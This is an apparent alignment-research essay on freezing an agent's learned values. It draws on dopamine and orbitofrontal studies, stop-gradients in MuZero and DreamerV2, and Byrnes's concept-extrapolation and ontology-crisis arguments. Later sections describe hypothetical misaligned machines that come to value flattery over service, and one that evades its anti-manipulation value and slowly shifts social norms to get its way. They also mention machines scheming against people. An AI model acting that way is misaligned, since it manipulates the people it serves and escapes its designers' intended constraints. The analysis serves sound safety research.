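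Rats keep making familiar choices when the orbitofrontal cortex is silenced, as one would expect if the brain stores ways of acting. Another double dissociation in people also fits this idea. Patients with amnesia learned normally to guess which of two outcomes a set of cues predicted, although they remembered little about the training. Patients with Parkinson's disease, which impairs the striatum, remembered the training but didn't learn to guess the outcomes. This shows that people can learn what to do without learning the facts about it, but what they learned could have been either a habit or a stored value.

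The evidence that brains compute value when they need it is strongest for changed and unfamiliar choices. Rats needed the orbitofrontal cortex to adjust their choices after a meal, and it helped them compare pellets they had never compared before. They didn't need it for practiced choices, so they probably compute value on some occasions and rely on something stored on others.

### Why an injury is not a freeze

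An injury removes a part and its function, while a freeze keeps the part working but stops it from changing. The two can have opposite effects. Suppose the woman's critic values the bakery door at 10, and then the rolls go stale and are worth 2. If the critic is frozen, the error is $2 - 10 = -8$ every morning. If she has lost her critic, the estimate is zero and the error is $2 - 0 = +2$. If these errors train the actor, the freeze keeps making her less likely to go in, while the injury keeps making her more likely to.

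Bad decisions by patients with frontal injuries are therefore not evidence that a machine with a frozen critic would decide badly. Gardner's results in rats show that other parts of the brain can handle familiar choices, but they don't show that freezing is harmless. In a machine, those other parts might go on learning after the freeze.

Freezing a critic very early resembles an injury in one respect. The critic has no weights for anything the machine learns about later, so it would respond to a broken promise no more than a missing critic would, unless promises shared features with something it already valued. This is another reason to take the infant cases seriously, even though those patients lost brain tissue and not just the ability to change it.

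The experiment on area 13 comes closer to a real freeze. If the drug had largely worn off by the time the monkeys chose, the area was working again but had not updated the food's value, so the monkeys kept choosing a food they no longer wanted, as they should if the value were frozen, at least for one meal. Blocking the chemical steps by which connections change would come closer still. Phelps and LeDoux list several of these steps in the amygdala, including the production of new proteins. A drug that blocked one of them without affecting the cells' firing would stop an animal from learning new fears while it kept its old ones.

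Testing a machine would not require such a drug. A designer could make three copies of the machine, delete the critic from one, freeze it in another and let it keep learning in the third. She could then give all three the same new experiences and test what each had learned separately from what it chose.

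## Whether value and knowledge are taught by separate signals

Blocking just the signal that teaches value could come closer to a freeze than an injury does, but only if a different signal teaches knowledge. If the same signal teaches both, blocking it also stops the animal from learning about the world.

### Rats that learned a maze without food

In 1930 Edward Tolman and Charles Honzik published an experiment in which three groups of rats ran through a maze. One group always found food at the end, another never did, and the third found food only from day 11 onward. Each rat had one run a day, according to Macmillan's *Latent learning of a maze*, a textbook figure based on the data.

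The researchers counted each rat's wrong turns over 17 days. In the results shown in Macmillan's *Latent Learning*, errors fell steadily in the group that always found food and only slightly in the group that never did. The third group's errors stayed close to those of the unfed rats for ten days, then dropped sharply on day 12, after a single meal. Ormrod (2008) notes that these rats went on to do better than the rats that had found food from the start.

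A learner using only the simplest temporal-difference rule could not have improved so quickly. In the bakery example, the reward changed the estimate for the door on the first morning and the estimate for the corner on the second. In a maze with ten turns, the food would change the estimate for the first turn only after about ten runs. The rats needed only one run, so they must already have known the layout. In terms of $V = M \cdot r$, they had spent ten days learning the table $M$ and needed only one new entry in the list of rewards $r$.

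This is the classic example of latent learning, but the evidence has some weaknesses. Tolman and Honzik took the three groups from two separate studies. The unfed rats also improved a little, perhaps because they found being let out of the maze mildly rewarding. But such a weak reward would not explain why the third group improved so suddenly after one meal.

Latent learning is good evidence that a brain can gain knowledge without food or any other obvious reward, but it doesn't show which signal inside the brain teaches that knowledge.

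### The classical account of dopamine

Dopamine is the best-known candidate for the signal that teaches value. Dopamine neurons in the midbrain behave like the prediction error $\delta$. They fire in a burst when an unexpected reward arrives. Once a cue reliably predicts the reward, the burst comes at the cue instead, and if the reward then fails to arrive, the neurons fire less than usual.

*Updating dopamine reward signals* (Schultz, 2013) describes the dopamine response as driven mainly by reward, and says that punishment and merely striking events have little effect on it in well-controlled experiments. The response also varies with how much the animal likes a reward rather than with the reward's physical size.

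*Striatal Dopamine Signals and Reward Learning* explains how such a signal could change behavior. When dopamine reaches certain cells in the striatum, it strengthens only the inputs that were active just before. If a rat hears a tone and then gets food, the connections that carried the tone grow stronger. The rule $\Delta w = \alpha\,\delta\,\phi$ changes a critic's weights in the same way.

If dopamine corrected only the critic, value and knowledge would be taught by separate signals, as Byrnes expects, with the senses correcting the world model. Blocking a rat's dopamine bursts would then stop its values from changing, but the rat would still learn its way around mazes.

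### Dopamine bursts between two neutral events

A 2017 experiment by Melissa Sharpe, Geoffrey Schoenbaum and colleagues gives a reason to doubt that value and knowledge are taught by separate signals. It used sensory preconditioning, in which a rat first experiences two neutral events in a row, such as a tone followed by a light, and later gets food after the light. If the rat then looks for food when it hears the tone, it must have learned that the tone leads to the light. *Preconditioned cues have no value* explains why researchers think this method isolates knowledge from stored value. The tone never comes before food, so it has no chance to gain a value of its own.

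The researchers combined this method with *blocking*. Animals learn little about a cue if another cue already predicts what follows. Suppose a rat knows that cue A leads to cue X. If A and a new cue C now appear together, followed by X, there is nothing surprising about X, and the rat learns little about C. The team gave rats 16 pairings of A and X on the first day. On the second day they presented several combinations, each followed by X:

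| Cues before X | Activation of dopamine neurons | Expected without activation |
|---|---|---|
| A and C | for 2 seconds, as X began | little learning about C |
| A and D | 2 to 3 minutes after X ended | little learning about D |
| E and F, both new | none | normal learning about F |

The researchers gave 18 of the rats a light-sensitive protein, then activated the neurons with a laser. Another 19 rats received the laser light but not the protein. Over the next four days, all the rats learned that X led to sugar pellets. Finally, they presented C, D and F without food and counted how often the rats looked in the food cup.

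Both groups looked for food more often in response to F than to D, so blocking had worked. The control rats treated C like D. The rats with the protein looked for food significantly more often in response to C than to D, even though the laser was used at a point in training when there was no food. The artificial dopamine burst had apparently made them learn that C led to X.

To test whether the burst had only made C attractive, the team made five of the rats ill after they ate the pellets, and five others ill at a different time. The rats that now associated the pellets with illness responded less to C, which a general feeling that C was good would not explain. So C must have made them expect those particular pellets.

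Artificial activation shows only that dopamine can teach such a link, and the bursts lasted longer than natural ones usually do. In a second experiment, the researchers therefore silenced the dopamine neurons for two and a half seconds as one neutral cue ended and the next began. These rats did not learn the link normally, which suggests that the brain's own dopamine helps to teach it.

Roughley, Marcus and Killcross (2021), in *Dopamine D1 and D2 Receptors Are Important for Learning About Neutral-Valence Relationships*, found something similar with a mild shock in place of food. Drugs that block either of two types of dopamine receptor weakened rats' learning about pairs of neutral events. But the drugs acted throughout the body, so this result provides little evidence about brief bursts of dopamine or which part of the brain they reach.

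### Did the burst add value after all?

The food-cup results could still fit the classical account if they reflect a little value that dopamine adds to a cue, rather than knowledge. *Dopamine transients do not act as model-free prediction errors during associative learning* describes two further tests. In the first, rats went to the food cup more often for a cue that researchers had paired with dopamine bursts, but the cue did not work as a reward in its own right. A cue with a high stored value should have done so.

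The second test used the fact that, in sensory preconditioning, more pairings of two neutral cues strengthen the later response at first, but too many weaken it. Rats usually get 12 pairings, and 48 are enough to weaken the response. Extra dopamine bursts during the pairings should make rats respond more if dopamine adds value, but bring on the decline sooner if it speeds up learning about the link. The paper reports that dopamine sped up this overlearning without adding value.

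Another reply is that dopamine may only permit learning. A brain might need some dopamine to form any new connection, just as a student needs to be awake to learn French, but the dopamine would not carry the correction. In *Striatal dopamine signals errors in prediction across different informational domains*, Costa, Shimbo and colleagues (2025) tested this by measuring dopamine in rats while cue A led to cue B and cue C led to cue D, without any food. All four cues produced a burst of dopamine at first. The bursts weakened with repetition, but those for the predicted cues, B and D, weakened faster and further.

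To test whether the bursts had weakened only because the cues were no longer new, the researchers reversed the order in five other rats, so that B came before A and D before C. The bursts for B and D returned at once, although the rats had heard both cues many times. They also returned when the researchers swapped the cues so that A led to D. These results fit an error signal better than a response to novelty or a signal that only permits learning.

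### What kind of error dopamine might report

Matthew Gardner, Schoenbaum and Samuel Gershman proposed in 2018 that dopamine reports errors about the features of events, with reward as one feature among many. Their proposal uses the successor representation. Let $M_j(s)$ be how much of feature $j$ the learner expects after situation $s$, with later occurrences counting for less. The error for that feature is

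$$\delta_j = \phi_j(s') + \gamma M_j(s') - M_j(s)$$

This is the temporal-difference rule with feature $j$ in place of the reward. The animal learns when to expect that feature, whether it is the taste of sugar or a flash of light.

The rule can explain the blocking result. Suppose A already predicts X with a strength of 1 and C predicts it with a strength of 0. When both come before X, their combined prediction is 1, which matches X's strength of 1, so the error is zero. An artificial burst makes the error positive, and C then begins to predict X.

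This account raises the question of how a brain could tell an error about sugar from an error about light if both cause a dopamine burst. Different dopamine neurons might respond to different errors. *Dopamine neuron ensembles signal the content of sensory prediction errors* (Stalnaker, Howard and colleagues, 2019) reports that the pattern of activity across a group of these neurons carries information about what was unexpected.

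Huijeong Jeong, Vijay Namboodiri and colleagues argued in 2022 that dopamine helps animals learn what causes what. In their theory, dopamine marks an event, such as getting food, as important enough for the animal to learn its causes. The animal then looks back for events that tend to come before food. Suppose a bell rings 20 times and food follows five of those times, but food never arrives without the bell. The bell is a good candidate for a cause because it came before every meal, even though food follows it only a quarter of the time.

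The two sides are still testing their theories on the details of dopamine activity, such as the slow rises that sometimes come before a reward. In *Mesolimbic dopamine ramps reflect environmental timescales*, Floeder, Jeong and colleagues (2025) link these rises to the timing of events in an animal's surroundings. In their review *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors*, Dudhabhate and Costa (2026) still count the reward-error account among the most influential ideas in neuroscience, but acknowledge that it is controversial.

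The feature-error and causal accounts have much the same consequence for someone hoping to freeze values. If either is right, an animal without dopamine bursts would learn less about both reward and the world.

What an animal knows about the world can also affect the reward prediction error signal itself. Sadacca, Jones and Schoenbaum (2016), in *Midbrain dopamine neurons compute inferred and cached value prediction errors*, found that dopamine neurons in rats respond to a cue that has never come before food if the rat can work out that it leads to food. Costa and colleagues found that this kind of response depended partly on the orbitofrontal cortex. Rats with the outer part of that area silenced still preferred a cue they had learned to associate with food, but they no longer treated a neutral cue that led to that cue as special.

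### A dopamine signal that teaches actions

Some dopamine neurons seem not to respond to reward at all. In *Dopaminergic action prediction errors serve as a value-free teaching signal* (2025), Greenstreet, Martinez Vergara and colleagues trained mice to go left or right for a reward depending on whether they heard mostly low or mostly high tones. The researchers measured dopamine in the tail (rear end) and the lower part of the striatum.

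Dopamine in the lower part of the striatum responded to reward as expected. In the tail of the striatum, it rose when the mouse moved toward the side opposite the recording site. This response shrank as the mice learned the task and grew when white noise replaced a familiar sound. Unexpectedly large or small rewards had no significant effect on it. Greenstreet and colleagues call the signal an *action prediction error* because it reflects how unexpected an action is in a given situation. It corresponds to the term $c(a) - H(a)$ in the habit formula of Miller and colleagues, in which repetition strengthens an action regardless of reward.

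The signal also affected learning. When the researchers boosted dopamine in the tail as a mouse made its choice, the mouse gradually came to favor that choice. Boosting it after the outcome had no such effect. Mice that had lost the dopamine neurons leading to the tail learned more slowly and never became as good at the task.

Repetition alone could not have taught the task. A computer model with only the action signal kept choosing left and right at random, because it was repeating its own random choices. With both signals, the model learned faster than with the reward signal alone. It first learned the right answers from the reward signal, and the action signal then turned them into habits. The mice followed a similar course. Silencing cells in the tail had little effect on their choices early in training but a large effect later.

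### Switching the targets off separately

The mouse experiment suggests that blocking habit learning could leave reward learning mostly intact. In the sound task, boosting dopamine in the tail of the striatum changed the mice's choices, while boosting it in the lower striatum at the moment of choice did not. When the mice were free to choose either side, boosting dopamine in the lower striatum changed their choices and boosting it in the tail did not. This is a double dissociation between two teaching signals, but neither is obviously a signal for knowledge about the world.

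Separating reward from facts looks less promising. Costa and colleagues recorded dopamine in the nucleus accumbens, in the lower striatum, and in an area of the upper inner striatum. In both places, dopamine tracked errors about neutral cues in the first stage of the experiment and errors about reward in the second. Blocking dopamine in either place might therefore disrupt both kinds of learning.

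Separate neurons could still carry the two errors to the same place. The method used in that study measures the dopamine released by many nerve fibers together, so it can't show whether the same fibers respond to both. Greenstreet and colleagues suggest a similar division in the tail of the striatum, where genetically different dopamine neurons may carry the signals for threat and movement. If different neurons also carried the signals for reward and neutral cues, a researcher could silence one group without the other, but nobody appears to have found such a division.

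Researchers also disagree about the boundaries between areas. Greenstreet and colleagues think that movement-related dopamine throughout the striatum may be free of value. *Striatal dopamine signals reflect perceived cue–action–outcome associations in mice* reports strong similarities between areas, with signals in the upper outer striatum closely resembling errors in predicting the value of actions. That area is important for habits, so some habits may depend on value.

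Even if one signal teaches both value and knowledge, a brain could store them in different connections, as the learner whose 200 modules all receive the same prediction error does. An engineer copying the brain could then block the signal only at the connections that predict reward. Doing this in an animal would require identifying those connections.

### Shared features and the stop-gradient

The designer of a machine can choose which errors train which weights. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes two common arrangements. The actor and critic can be separate networks, or they can share most of a network and have separate final layers, called *heads*. Sharing saves computation because both heads can use the same features, but training either head can change the features the other uses.

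A network usually learns by calculating the *gradient*, which is how much a slight change in each weight would change the error. The calculation starts at the output and works backwards, so an error in the critic's estimate can change the features as well as the critic's own weights.

Suppose a feature represents the number of loaves on a shelf. The world model computes it as $\phi = u x$, where $x$ is an input of 1 and $u$ is a weight of 2, and the critic multiplies it by a weight $w$ of 3. The critic's estimate is 6, but the bread turns out to be delicious and the reward is 10. If the learner is reducing half the squared error, the gradients are

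$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w} = (6-10)\times 2 = -8 \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial u} = (6-10)\times 3 \times 1 = -12$$

With a learning rate of 0.01, $w$ rises to 3.08 and $u$ rises to 2.12. The feature now represents 2.12 loaves, although there are still two on the shelf. The machine has raised its estimate of the amount of bread because the bread was rewarding.

Freezing only $w$ would not solve the problem. The error would keep raising $u$ until the feature reached about 3.33 and the estimate reached 10. The critic's weight would still be 3, as the designer intended, but the machine would have learned to value the shelf more by exaggerating what was on it. In practice, other errors that train the same feature would counteract this change, but perhaps not completely.

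A *stop-gradient* prevents this. It passes the feature $u$ to the critic unchanged but treats it as a constant when gradients are calculated. The second gradient becomes zero, so only the world model's errors can change $u$. A programmer can also apply a stop-gradient only at certain times. *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (Garcin, McInroe and colleagues, 2025) describes an algorithm, PPG, whose shared version lets the critic change the features only during a separate phase of training.

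### MuZero and Dreamer

DeepMind's game-playing program MuZero uses value to decide what its world model learns. One part of the program turns recent images into an internal state, another predicts the next internal state and the reward after a given move, and a third estimates value and suggests moves. It trains all three by looking several steps ahead and adding up its errors about reward ($r$), value ($v$) and policy ($p$):

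$$L = \sum_{k=0}^{K}\left(\ell^r_k + \ell^v_k + \ell^p_k\right)$$

No term in the training objective rewards the program for predicting the next image. If clouds drift across the screen without affecting the score or the best move, training does not reward the program for representing them. This is efficient for a program that plays one game, because it can ignore anything irrelevant to winning.

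Freezing MuZero's values would leave little to teach it about the world. If a designer removed the value and policy terms from the training loss, only the reward term would remain, and MuZero would learn only what helped it predict rewards. If she kept those terms but froze the weights that produce the value estimate, errors from those terms could still change the internal states, as they changed the count of loaves.

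The Dreamer programs, which include DreamerV2, learn mainly by predicting what they will see. In DreamerV2, the world model's loss is, in outline,

$$L_{\text{model}} = \ell^{\text{image}} + \ell^{\text{reward}} + \ell^{\text{end}} + \ell^{\text{state}}$$

The first three terms of the world model's loss measure its errors about the image, the reward and whether the game has ended. The last term trains it to predict its next internal state before it sees the next image. A stop-gradient prevents the critic's errors from changing how the world model forms these states, so a designer could freeze the critic and keep training the world model on images.

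Reward still influences the features somewhat, because the world model has to predict it. The DreamerV2 paper tested how much this mattered on Atari games. The program played about as well overall when errors in predicting reward were kept from changing its internal states, but its performance collapsed when the same was done with errors in predicting images. In those games, at least, the program could learn useful features without help from reward.

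Separating the two signals can lead a model to leave out small details that affect value. DreamerV2 did badly at *Video Pinball*, and its developers suspected the cause was the ball's size, a single pixel. A model that learns by reproducing images loses very little by leaving out one pixel, and the stop-gradient prevents the critic from correcting the omission. In MuZero, errors about value would have trained the model to represent the ball. A machine built like Dreamer could likewise miss small details that matter a great deal to people.

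### What actors and critics learn when they are apart

Garcin and colleagues studied how features change when an actor and critic stop sharing them. They trained agents on Procgen, a set of 16 video games with many levels, and measured the *mutual information* between the features and various facts about the game. Mutual information is how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. For example, a feature that shows which of two equally likely levels the agent is in carries one bit of information about the level.

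For agents trained with PPO, the method used for the maze-solving network, giving the actor and critic separate features changed the amounts as follows, compared with shared features:

| Information about | Actor's features | Critic's features |
|---|---|---|
| Which training level the agent is in | −20% | +35% |
| The value of the situation | +37% | +41% |
| Which action came between two successive moments | +23% | −48% |
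| Whether two moments were successive | −96% | +324% |

The actor's features kept almost no information about how one moment leads to the next, while the critic's carried more than four times as much as the shared features. The researchers explain this with an imaginary machine that inspects parts on an assembly line. The right action depends only on whether the current part is faulty, while future reward depends on how many parts are left. A perfect inspector earns the same reward for rejecting a bad part as for accepting a good one, so the best features for estimating value may not show whether the current part is faulty.

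Separate features also improved performance. An agent with separate features outperformed one with shared features and four times as many parameters, so keeping the actor and critic separate doesn't necessarily make an agent less capable.

But a critic with its own features also contains knowledge about the world. These agents had no separate world model, and their critics learned a lot about which situations follow which. Freezing such a critic completely would freeze that knowledge too, and the critic would misjudge the situation if the assembly line later became longer. A critic that takes its input from a world model, as Dreamer's does, is easier to freeze without this problem because the model can do more of the learning about the world.

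### Values still choose the experiences

Surprisingly, the table shows that the actor's features carried 37% more information about value after the separation, even though the critic's errors could no longer change them. The critic could now influence the actor only through its estimates, which helped determine which actions the training strengthened.

Garcin and colleagues found that the critic gave the actor more information about value by leading the agent to situations that contained more of it. They measured how much such information was in the images the agent saw and what share of it the actor's features kept. The images contained more, while the share hardly changed, so the actor had become little better at picking the information out. In most cases, the critic's influence made the agent perform worse.

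A stop-gradient prevents errors about value from directly changing the world model's weights, but the model might still have learned different things if the machine had a different goal.

Suppose a machine spends nine days out of ten in a bakery because it values bread, and the other day in a library. Its average prediction error is 1 in the bakery and 4 in the library. Halving the error in the bakery lowers the overall average by $0.9 \times 0.5 = 0.45$, while halving the error in the library lowers it by only $0.1 \times 2 = 0.2$. If the machine's world model has room for only one of these improvements, it will learn more about the bakery, where its predictions are already better.

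Freezing the machine's values would make this imbalance last, because the machine would keep returning to the bakery. Its makers could give the world model extra data about the library. They could also let something other than the critic choose where the machine goes on some days, though it would bring home less bread on those days. Either way, they would have to decide for themselves what the machine needed to learn about.

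## Whether a frozen value keeps its meaning as concepts change

Suppose a machine has a separate critic that takes its input from a world model. The designer has set the critic's learning rate to zero, and a stop-gradient prevents errors about value from changing the world model. The critic's weights will stay the same, but the features they multiply will keep changing as the world model learns.

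### One concept becomes two

Suppose the machine serves customers in a bakery. At the freeze, its world model has a single feature for "the person is pleased", which is 1 when a customer leaves smiling, and the critic gives this feature a weight of 2. Customers smile when they get the bread they needed and also when the machine praises their taste. The machine doesn't distinguish the two, so it values each at 2.

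The world model then goes on learning. It finds that customers who got the right bread usually come back and that customers it merely flattered usually don't. A single feature can't predict both, so the model comes to use two, "well served" and "flattered". What the machine now wants depends on what happens to the old unit, the one with the weight of 2:

| The old unit | Value of serving well | Value of flattering |
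|---|---|---|
| comes to mean "well served" | 2 | 0 |
| comes to mean "flattered" | 0 | 2 |
| falls silent, and two new units take over | 0 | 0 |

The first outcome is probably what the designer would have wanted. In the second, the machine flatters people and places no value on whether they get their bread. In the third, it places no value on its customers, because the new units appeared after the freeze and never acquired a weight. The critic's weights are identical in all three cases. In the second case, the feature for a well-served customer goes from 1 to 0, so the estimate changes by $w \cdot \Delta\phi = 2 \times (0 - 1) = -2$. The estimate would fall by the same amount if the machine learned that the customer had left unhappy.

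The world model's training does not favor the first outcome, because the model predicts return visits equally well whichever unit carries which meaning. If errors about value could change the features, they might at least move the old unit towards whatever earned reward, but the stop-gradient prevents this.

A value can also change when the machine has learned nothing. Suppose the world model predicts the chance of a return visit by multiplying the old feature by 0.8. If further training halves the feature from 1 to 0.5 and doubles the multiplier to 1.6, the prediction is still 0.8, but the frozen critic's estimate falls from 2 to 1. A programmer can prevent this by fixing the scale of every feature. It is harder to stop a large network from mixing its features in one layer and separating them again in the next, which would leave its predictions unchanged but make a frozen readout's estimates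 wrong.

Byrnes's picture of the brain's critic is close to one weight per feature, with some apparent exceptions. For example, people can enjoy the thought of an enemy's defeat even though they dislike the enemy. In a passage of *[Valence series] 2. Valence & Normativity* that he rewrote in June 2026, Byrnes attributes this to innate drives overriding the critic, and claims only that the critic's own guess is roughly linear. Freezing the critic would freeze that guess but leave the overrides working.

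An experiment could measure how often a frozen critic would go wrong like this. A researcher could train an agent, freeze its critic, and record the critic's estimates for a fixed set of situations, then train the world model on something unrelated and record the estimates again. Any change in the estimates would come from changes in the features, since the situations would be the same. A second copy of the agent with frozen features would show how much the estimates vary for other reasons. In his posts on this problem, Byrnes argues from examples and reports no such test. The roles of individual channels in the Heist network drifted during training, which suggests that features do change, but doesn't show how those changes would affect a frozen critic's estimates.

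### Ontological crises and the pointers problem

An agent's *ontology* is the set of things and properties in its model of the world. If an agent's goal refers to things in its model and the agent then replaces the model, the goal may no longer refer to anything. In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011), Peter de Blanc called this an ontological crisis and argued that such an agent needs a definite procedure for resolving it before it can plan.

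He proposed looking for a map between the old model and the new one that matches states that respond to the agent's actions in similar ways. The agent then uses the map to apply its old goal to the new model's states. In the bakery, suppose the old model predicted that 80% of pleased customers and 20% of displeased ones would return within a week, and the new model predicts 85% for well-served customers and 30% for flattered ones. "Well served" is then closest to "pleased", and "flattered" is closest to "displeased". If being displeased had a value of 0, the machine would now value good service at 2 and flattery at 0.

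The method gets the right answer here because well-served customers happen to come back. If those customers had bought enough bread for two weeks while flattered customers returned for more praise, the method would have transferred the value of 2 to flattery. Matching concepts by their predictions preserves what the old concept was good at predicting, but the designer may have cared about that concept for another reason.

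Wentworth's *The Pointers Problem* (2020) describes the same difficulty between two minds. People mostly care about things in their own models of the world, such as a friend's happiness, rather than patterns of light on their retinas. To help them, a machine has to find what corresponds to those things in its own model, and there might be nothing. For example, someone may want to protect her family's honor, but a machine that predicts people from their brain chemistry has no variable for honor. Freezing a critic creates this problem inside one machine, which has to use its later model to work out what its earlier model referred to.

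One reader of *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* described how this could affect a planner. "Don't be misleading" is a fuzzy idea, so the planner has to define it more precisely before using it to judge a detailed plan. It may choose a definition that its makers would reject.

### What happens when a concept meets a new case

Byrnes calls this problem *concept extrapolation* and considers it the main danger of updating a machine's desires too little. He regards the concepts people want machines to care about, such as flourishing, helpfulness or following instructions, as loose bundles of associations that shift as the machine learns and thinks. His 2023 proposal, *Plan for mediocre alignment of brain-like [model-based RL] AGI*, would give "human flourishing" a very high weight, and so would build on what he now calls "shifting sand".

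A concept can be hard to apply even before it splits, when a new case fits only some of its associations. Byrnes's example is whether it is helpful to deconvert an unhappy religious fundamentalist. Deconversion might make the person happier and better informed, but they never asked for it and might be horrified by the idea. Someone who was unsure would keep thinking about the question from different angles, and her social instincts would react to each one until she reached a view.

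Byrnes doubts that a machine with an edited critic would do anything similar. It might form a preference more or less at random. It might dislike every unfamiliar option and do nothing until less cautious machines outcompeted it. Or it might drop the confused concept and build new ones that start with neutral valence, which would leave it callously indifferent, as in the third row of the bakery table.

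He also thinks people underestimate the problem because words like "flourishing" are largely synonyms for "good". When people ask whether some strange future would count as flourishing, they consult their own sense of right and wrong and apply the word to whatever they approve of, so the concept seems to extend reliably to new cases. A machine that had learned the concept as a pattern, without human-like social instincts, would have to judge new cases from the pattern alone.

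Language models already give sensible answers about odd moral cases, so they look like a counterexample. Byrnes replies that these cases aren't new to the models, because the internet is full of science fiction and people's reactions to it. He thinks truly unfamiliar situations do exist, and compares them to how the present day would look to an ancient Egyptian.

A reader responded to Byrnes's Egyptian example by pointing out that, by ancient Egyptian standards, modern people do very badly at worshipping Ra. The Egyptians might come around to modern morality after enough reflection, but modern people would say that whether or not it was true. So it isn't clear that humans extend their own concepts well either, even with all their instincts in place. Byrnes answered that he might have been thinking about the supposed illusion the wrong way and might write more about it. The reader's point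 weakens the comparison with humans, but it gives a designer no reason to expect a machine with a frozen critic to do better.

People also disagree about how bad the failures would be. Some expect a machine with a badly extended concept to scheme against people and wipe them out. Others expect it to go off course gradually, or to produce a future that is good but much worse than it could have been. Byrnes leans towards the more drastic outcomes. One reason is that he thinks most common-sense ideas about what is good rest on confused concepts that won't survive a better understanding of the world. He admits this is closer to a feeling than an argument.

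### The search for concepts that don't shift

If vague concepts are the problem, a designer could look for precise ones. If a concept has one clear meaning and any good model of the world would contain it, it should still be there after the machine has revised everything else, and the weight attached to it would keep its meaning. Byrnes associates this hope with Jeremy Gillen and some researchers who work on natural abstractions.

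Byrnes says this research is "not obviously doomed", but he doesn't know of any concept that meets all its requirements. The concept would have to stay clear in every future the machine could bring about, be safe for a powerful machine to pursue single-mindedly, and be useful enough to help society withstand other, uncontrolled machines. Clear concepts are fairly easy to find. The number of carbon atoms in a lump of diamond is clear enough, for example, but a machine that pursued it single-mindedly would not be safe.

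The requirement about future worlds is less obvious. To decide whether to introduce a new technology, a machine has to judge a world in which people use it. That world might have different natural abstractions from the present one, just as a world with the internet has categories that a medieval village lacked. The machine's own plans could therefore make a concept vague that is natural now. Byrnes raised this with Wentworth in 2022 and reports that they talked past each other and didn't settle it.

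### Empowerment and corrigibility

In May 2026 Byrnes applied this worry to some of the concepts safety researchers most often propose as targets. A *corrigible* machine lets its supervisors correct it or switch it off, and an *empowering* one helps people get what they want. In *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*, he argues that both concepts depend on the difference between good advice and manipulation, which in turn depends on a false picture of free will.

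He traces the picture to how people explain behavior. If you watch someone drink coffee, you can't predict exactly how her arm will move, but you can predict that the coffee will end up in her mouth. You explain this by saying she wants it, and you treat the want as having no cause. People explain manipulation in a similar way. If Bob lies to Ahmed about what a button does and Ahmed presses it, they trace the press back to Bob's will and see Ahmed as Bob's instrument.

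But wants have causes. An empty stomach releases a hormone that makes people want food, and a true fact can change what someone wants just as a lie can. Byrnes expects a capable machine to form accurate beliefs about people, and he thinks the idea of an uncaused will makes less sense the better the machine can predict them. Someone balancing a pile of rocks doesn't wonder whether she is respecting the rocks' choices. A machine might come to see people similarly, as systems that respond to what happens to them. It could then keep a strong frozen weight on "don't manipulate people" while planning with a model that no longer used the concept of manipulation.

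Byrnes looked for a more exact definition of manipulation that would survive. Several candidates fail in instructive ways:

- **Penalize any change in what people want**, compared with what they would have wanted if the machine had done nothing. This would discourage the machine from telling people true and useful facts.
- **Make the machine indifferent to what people end up wanting.** Byrnes wants a machine that can explain difficult ideas, and he doubts that it could do so without caring whether people understood. What people believe affects what they want.
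- **Define an agent as something whose ends are easier to predict than its means.** By this test, a person brainwashed into loving paperclips is still an agent if he makes them cleverly enough.

He thinks another idea worth considering is to compare people's views with those they would reach after unlimited reflection in good conditions. But he doesn't know what reward or training would give a brain-like machine such an abstract aim.

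Byrnes takes seriously the objection that people get by with the same muddled concepts. The moon seems to follow him when he walks at night, but he could still work at NASA planning routes to it. A young machine might likewise acquire human-like intuitions about free will and accomplish a great deal before they caused trouble. But a NASA engineer succeeds because she calculates with a different model of the moon. If a machine used an accurate model of people to plan its dealings with them, while its concept of manipulation belonged to a cruder model, that concept might not restrain it. Humans who become good at influencing others don't seem very restrained either, and Byrnes notes that they tend to call what they do inspiration or leadership.

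The argument may prove less than it seems to. Even a perfect model of people would need a feature for what people *call* manipulation, because they get angry about it and pass laws against it. A frozen weight could stay attached to that feature, and the machine would then avoid whatever people regarded as manipulation at the time. But Byrnes worries that a machine with other strong desires could slowly shift social norms until people no longer objected to what it wanted to do.

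A commenter whom others in the thread call John gave a reason to expect a sturdier concept. He argued that a general problem-solver splits a task into subtasks, and that each part of the system could do its own subtask more easily by taking over the other parts. A system whose parts constantly did this would be useless, so any capable mind must have some way to stop its parts from manipulating one another. Different minds may arrive at the same one. He conceded that his argument doesn't reveal what the concept is.

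Byrnes doubts that human minds contain separate parts of this kind. He compares making a plan to examining a detail of a large painting while keeping the rest in the back of your mind. John answered that people often do lose sight of the larger goal. Even if John is right about capable minds, a designer would still have to get the machine to apply its internal rule to humans. A machine whose goal is to make paperclips can easily check whether something has corrupted one of its parts by testing whether the part still helps make paperclips. No such test works for people who are still figuring out what they want.

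### Knowledge that contains verdicts

Byrnes argues in *[Valence series] 3. Valence & Beliefs* that value also shapes knowledge. In his account, the world model receives valence as a sensory input, alongside sight, hunger and balance. It learns to predict valence as it learns to predict everything else, and it uses valence to sort things into categories.

As a result, many ordinary words express approval or disapproval. A speaker who hates nutmeg might say that a cook *seasons* a dish with salt but *contaminates* it with nutmeg. Checklists for recognizing a cult never mention disliking the group, although Byrnes thinks dislike is a large part of why people use the word. Other categories are nearly free of valence. Someone can love sparrows and hate hummingbirds and still count both as birds.

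A small calculation shows how a feeling can change a classification. Suppose a learner rates groups from 0 to 10 for how much ritual they have and from −5 to 5 for how much it likes them. Its typical religion is at (8, 4) and its typical cult is at (5, −5). It then meets a group with a ritual score of 7 that it dislikes, at −4. On ritual alone the group is 1 point from a religion and 2 from a cult, so the learner calls it a religion. With both scores, the distances are

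$$\sqrt{1^2 + 8^2} \approx 8.1 \qquad \sqrt{2^2 + 1^2} \approx 2.2$$

and the learner calls it a cult. If somebody now asks it a factual question about the group, it will answer with what it knows about cults.

Including value in a model of the world may be useful to the learner. Byrnes points out that brains build models of the world to make decisions, so whether something is good or bad is among the most important facts to record. Feelings can also be evidence. If murderers tended to wear purple shirts, people would come to dislike purple shirts, and their dislike would help them guess who was dangerous.

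A machine's knowledge can go on storing evaluations after its designer has frozen the critic. Suppose the frozen weights are 2 for bread and −3 for anything contaminated. The machine tries a nutmeg roll, and its programmed reward, which the designer has left on, is negative. The critic can't learn from this, but the world model records the bad valence and begins to class nutmeg rolls as contaminated. The next roll has a value of $2 - 3 = -1$, where the first had a value of 2, so the machine has acquired a new dislike without any change to the critic's weights.

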